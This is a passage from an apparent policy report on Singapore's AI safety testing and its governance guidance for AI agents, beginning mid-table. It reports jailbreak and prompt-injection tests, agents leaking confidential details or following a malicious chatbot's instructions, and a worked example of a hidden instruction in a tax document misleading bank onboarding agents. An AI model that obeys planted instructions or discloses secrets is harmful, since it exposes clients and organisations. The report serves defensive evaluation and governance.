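| Material | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | 12 workplace and personal tasks, run ten times per model by each institute |

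In the multilingual test, the partners translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Another language model judged the answers, and human annotators made the final decisions.

On average, annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, though within about 10 to 15%. However, both models handled privacy better in some other languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

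The exercise also showed the limits of automated judging. The judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that gave harmful details because they began with a warning. Vij and colleagues ran the full test only once per language and had few annotators, so the broad patterns are more reliable than small differences between languages.

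In the network's test of agents, Singapore led the work on data leakage and fraud, while the UK AI Security Institute led the work on cybersecurity. In Singapore's strand, some tasks were openly malicious, some had an attacker's instruction hidden in a file or web page, and others were ordinary requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely. All the tools were simulated.

One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, much lower rates than in the network's earlier tests of chatbots. An agent could score low without doing anything dangerous, because Seah and colleagues also counted it as a failure if the agent could not use its tools properly on benign tasks. In English, about 30% of these tasks failed in execution. The judge models were also less reliable than in the chatbot tests. They disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on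 the model and language, and were usually more lenient.

The Singapore and Korean institutes dealt with the first of these problems by scoring correctness and safety separately. None of their 12 tasks involved an attacker. In one, an agent had to schedule a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes included an internal reminder to consider suing that company. To do the task correctly and safely, the agent had to include the reminder in emails to its own side and leave it out of emails to the other company.

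No model was consistently both correct and safe across the tasks. In Singapore's runs, the three models were fully correct and fully safe between 16.7% and 58.3% of the time, and in Korea's between 15.0% and 35.0%. They met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria, but a single lapse can leak a secret. In another task, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop order asked for the supplier's confidential details and prices. Two of the models met every correctness criterion on this task in Singapore's runs, but none of their runs was fully safe.

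Under the definitions in this report, these are safety failures, although the outcome can be the same as in a security breach. Screening inputs for attacks would not have prevented them, because they did not involve an attack.

Baek and colleagues also found that the test setup affected the scores. The two institutes agreed on the tasks and scoring criteria but built their test environments separately. On the six tasks Singapore designed, the same model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's. Two accredited firms could likewise get quite different results for the same agent, so a client would need to know how each had set up its test.

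### Access to frontier models

The institute can test open-weight models, or buy access to commercial ones, without special permission. It needs the developer's cooperation to test a frontier model before its release. Singapore signed agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic in 2026, but neither guarantees early access.

IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum on 12 June committing them to "explore ways" to access frontier models for safety and security testing (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). They will also develop tests together, including tests of how safely models work in different languages. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer like OpenAI or Anthropic, but pointed out that Microsoft's cloud service offers both companies' models.

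Anthropic signed its memorandum with MDDI on 14 October and pledged to hold technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models. The agreement also covers incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, said that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models, according to Sarah Koh's *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* (2026). The government also has a financial interest in Anthropic, since its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is a major investor.

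Sellitto said that Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could. This partly meets Shanmugam's request for early warning, but Anthropic would decide when to share it.

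## Where security and safety meet: guidance on AI agents

An agent can do the same damage whether an attacker has manipulated it or it has misread an instruction. Suppose the clinic lets its chatbot send emails. The chatbot might send a patient's record to a stranger because a document contained a hidden command, or because it picked the wrong Mr Tan from the address book. Either way, the log could show the chatbot opening the record, writing the email and sending it.

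Both kinds of failure occurred when Google, CSA, GovTech and IMDA tested agents that operate a computer and browser as a person would. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that helped citizens apply for social assistance. In many cases, and without any attack, it included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. Another agent, which tested chatbots for safety, sometimes went to arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot instructed it to.

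### What CSA includes in its Addendum

CSA's advice on agents is in *Securing Agentic AI*, the Addendum to its 2024 documents. Teo announced the draft at a cybersecurity conference on 22 October 2025, according to CSA (2025), and the agency published version 1.0 on 17 June 2026.

In the Addendum, CSA uses the term "rogue actions" for harmful actions caused by an attacker or by a misunderstanding. Its controls include measures against hallucination, self-reflection (having the agent check its own work), limits on what an agent may do, and human approval. Some of this is safety advice, because hallucination can happen without an attacker.

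Yet CSA says the Addendum does not specifically address AI safety. In 2024 it was firmer, listing safety among the subjects the Guidelines did not seek to address, though it acknowledged some overlap. The newer wording allows for controls that also prevent accidents. It also means that an owner who has worked through the Addendum cannot assume the agent is safe.

CSA has a practical reason to cover accidents as well as attacks, because some controls work against both. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's collection of case studies, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets the records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them, whether the agent has reasoned badly or somebody has manipulated it. The hardware would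 not stop a mistake within the limits, such as approving an invalid expense claim that is under the cap.

### From workflow to controls

A system owner who follows the Addendum works in four steps:

1. Map the workflow, including the places where an attacker could get in.
2. Place the system on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 3.
3. Identify its capabilities.
4. Choose controls to match.

CSA recommends taint tracing for the mapping. The owner marks data from untrusted sources as tainted and follows it from step to step to see which tools it could influence. If text from a stranger's email can reach an agent that makes payments, the owner needs a control somewhere along that path.

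According to CrowdStrike's *Request for Comment Response* (2025), the draft sorted capabilities into cognitive, interaction and operational. Roughly, these are how an agent reasons and plans, what it communicates with, and what it can carry out. Sorting systems by capability is more useful than sorting them by product type, since one "assistant" may only summarise documents while another can also delete them.

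To monitor agents, CSA's draft recommended sending their calls to other systems through a central gateway, passing the logs to the security team, and being able to cut off an agent's access if something looked wrong. According to CrowdStrike, CSA accepted that customers who rent agents as an online service might be unable to trace data inside the product. CSA suggested they use the method to question the vendor, have testers attack the system, and get formal acceptance of the remaining risks.

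### IMDA's framework for agents

IMDA's framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. The law firm CMS called it a global first in CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, four months after the original, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies. It has four dimensions:

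- Assess and bound the risks upfront. The organisation decides whether a task suits an agent at all, then limits the agent's tools, data and permissions.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable. It divides responsibility among its own teams and its suppliers, and decides which actions need a person's approval.
- Implement technical controls and processes. It builds in safeguards, tests the agent, releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it.
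- Enable end-user responsibility. It tells users what the agent can do and trains employees who work with it.

IMDA groups the possible harms by outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Its description of data breaches covers both attackers who exploit an agent and agents that fail to recognise information as sensitive. IMDA therefore puts attacks and accidents in the same category, much as CSA does with "rogue actions".

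CSA has a numbered scale, while IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of things it can do. More autonomy makes an error more likely, and a wider action-space makes the consequences worse. An agent that plans freely but can only read public web pages may need less supervision than one that follows a fixed procedure and moves money.

IMDA prefers limits that the agent cannot ignore. A company that does not want its agent to delete records should block the delete function, because an instruction in the prompt may fail. IMDA also lists self-reflection among its sample controls, but companies should not rely on it too much because it may fail as well. An agent that has misunderstood a task may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work.

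Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agents fill in security questionnaires, added outside checks to the agent's self-reflection. A separate language model and numerical measures assess each answer, and the process stops if the agent fails three times. The agent still made mistakes because it drew on expired documents. Cyber Sierra fixed this by organising the source files so that the agent received only current ones.

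Version 1.5 also covers harms that arise from interactions between agents. A customer service agent might offer refunds to settle complaints while another agent, meant to protect revenue, blocks those refunds. Pricing agents at rival companies might watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without any instruction to collude. Each agent could be secure and do its own job correctly, so testing them one at a time could miss the problem.

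### Onboarding a bank client

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore includes automated client onboarding among the Addendum's practical examples. Suppose a bank uses three agents for this. One extracts information from the applicant's identity papers and tax documents, another checks it against outside databases and writes a risk assessment, and a third opens the account.

Under CSA's method, the bank would first map these steps and mark the uploaded files as untrusted. A dishonest applicant could hide a line in a tax document saying that the bank has already verified the source of the money. The extracting agent might copy the line into its summary, and the assessing agent might take it as fact. By tracing the file's contents, the bank would see that they can influence whether an account is opened.

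The bank would then judge the system's autonomy, which is higher if the agents choose which checks to run than if they follow a fixed order. Opening accounts is the capability that needs the tightest control because it changes the bank's records, so the bank could require an employee's approval before the system opens one. It could also follow IMDA's advice to make agents send each other information in a fixed format instead of free text, which makes it harder to hide an instruction in a message.

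Now suppose the applicant is honest, but the extracting agent reads an income of S$80,000 as S$800,000. Taint tracing is less useful here because the document is genuine and its figures are supposed to reach the risk assessment. CSA's controls for hallucination and human approval could still catch the mistake. IMDA would class it as an erroneous action. It recommends testing whether the agent completes the whole task accurately.

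The agents might also rate freelancers as riskier than salaried employees with the same means, because freelancers' paperwork looks unusual. IMDA's category of biased or unfair actions covers this, whereas CSA set fairness aside in 2024. An employee who approves one application at a time may never notice the pattern, so the bank would have to compare results across groups of applicants.

| Issue in onboarding | CSA's approach | IMDA's approach |
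|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in an uploaded file | Taint tracing, then controls along the path | Names prompt injection as a risk; refers to CSA for tracing |
| Misread income | Controls for hallucination; human approval | Accuracy tests; human approval |
| Agent with too much access | Limits on agency | Minimum necessary access; a separate identity for each agent |
| Unfair treatment of a group | Fairness outside the 2024 scope | A named type of risk |
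| Applicant unaware of dealing with an agent | Not a security matter | Disclosure and a human contact |
| Staff forget how to do the checks themselves | Not a security matter | Training to keep core skills |

The two documents' duties overlap on access, approval, monitoring and testing before release, so the bank can use one approval step and one set of logs for both, but must design them for both purposes. An employee who sees only the agent's summary may miss a planted claim as easily as a misread figure, so they need the original document to catch either. For testing, the bank could combine CSA's security checks with IMDA's kit for agents.

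OCBC, a large Singapore bank, already has a similar system at its private banking subsidiary. Agents read documents such as tax filings, company reports and dividend statements, then draft a memo on the source of a client's wealth. They start only when a set workflow calls them, and they cannot decide whether to accept the client. Staff review the results once the agents have assessed the documents, and again before approving the memo. If the reviewers notice a planted instruction or a misreading, the worst result should therefore be a bad draft.

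Reviewers may stop noticing errors if the drafts are usually right. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's work and how quickly they respond, because few changes and fast approvals can mean that they are approving without reading. Few changes could also mean that the drafts are good, so the bank would have to recheck a sample of approved memos to find out.

### The consultation on the Addendum

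The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG), which represents nearly 650 companies, and the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike both supported CSA's draft and asked for more practical detail.

AmChamSG's *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) asked how companies could do taint tracing without building expensive new systems. It also asked CSA to explain what counts as "adequate" human oversight, especially for irreversible decisions and for agents that act faster than people can follow.

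CrowdStrike suggested baseline controls, with an optional enhanced tier for agents that have more autonomy or could do more harm. It also asked CSA to show which controls are the vendor's job and which are the customer's when a company rents an agent. Both changes would help smaller firms, which may lack both the staff to choose from a long catalogue and access to the vendor's system. Some of CrowdStrike's other proposals, such as official recognition for platforms that bring security data together, would favour its own business, although it also asked CSA to keep the core guidance neutral between products.

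On consistency, AmChamSG and CrowdStrike focused mainly on international standards and existing obligations. AmChamSG wanted CSA to align its advice on sensitive data with existing cyber trust certifications instead of adding requirements for agents. It also proposed citing ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. CrowdStrike asked CSA to keep its guidance aligned with NIST's AI risk framework and ISO standards, and to link more prominently to Singapore's guidelines on personal data in AI systems.

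Neither mentioned IMDA's Model Framework. The edition for agents came out three weeks after the consultation closed, but the earlier editions were available. Companies may care more about documents that auditors and customers ask them to follow, and a voluntary framework has less force than a certification.

In its announcement of version 1.0, CSA thanks its partners but does not list changes from the draft or say which suggestions it accepted. Companies that took part would have to compare the two texts to learn whether CSA accepted theirs.

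IMDA answered some of the same questions in version 1.5. It recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments or permanently deleting data, and blocking an action by default if no supervisor is available. It says companies that rent agents should settle security duties by contract and ask vendors for features such as logs and restricted access keys. If a vendor cannot provide them, the company should consider another product or give the agent less to do. Version 1.5 still does not give customers the control-by-control division of duties that CrowdStrike wanted.

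### How the agencies coordinate

IMDA's guidance on agents refers readers to CSA's draft Addendum for threat modelling and taint tracing, whereas the two agencies' 2024 documents did not refer to each other. For a fuller list of controls, IMDA recommends both the draft Addendum and GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. The Addendum uses GovTech's risk taxonomy, so the agencies share some vocabulary.

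However, the links between the documents need updating. Version 1.5, which IMDA last updated on 5 June 2026, directs readers to the consultation draft of CSA's Addendum, and CSA released the final version twelve days later.

GovTech also uses agents itself. In October 2025 it gave its staff two coding assistants, but kept the assistants away from critical systems and external tool servers. It then prepared central logging and a list of approved servers before extending the programme to other agencies. IMDA published this as one of its case studies, so companies have a public sector example to copy as well as advice.

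The agencies have worked together most closely on personal agents. In May 2026 IMDA published a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that attackers had misused. The study drew on tests by CSA, GovTech and companies including Grab and Microsoft. IMDA advised users not to install OpenClaw on devices that hold sensitive data, to give the agent its own login details, and not to leave it unsupervised for long. CSA, GovTech and IMDA have also issued a joint advisory on personal agents. A single advisory suits individuals, who have no security or compliance team to combine separate documents.

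The agencies also divide cybersecurity work by sector. As the telecoms and media regulator, IMDA has its own Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce. A telecoms company that owns critical information infrastructure may therefore deal with IMDA on the governance of its AI agents and its resilience to frontier AI, but it must still submit incident reports and audits to CSA under the Cybersecurity Act.
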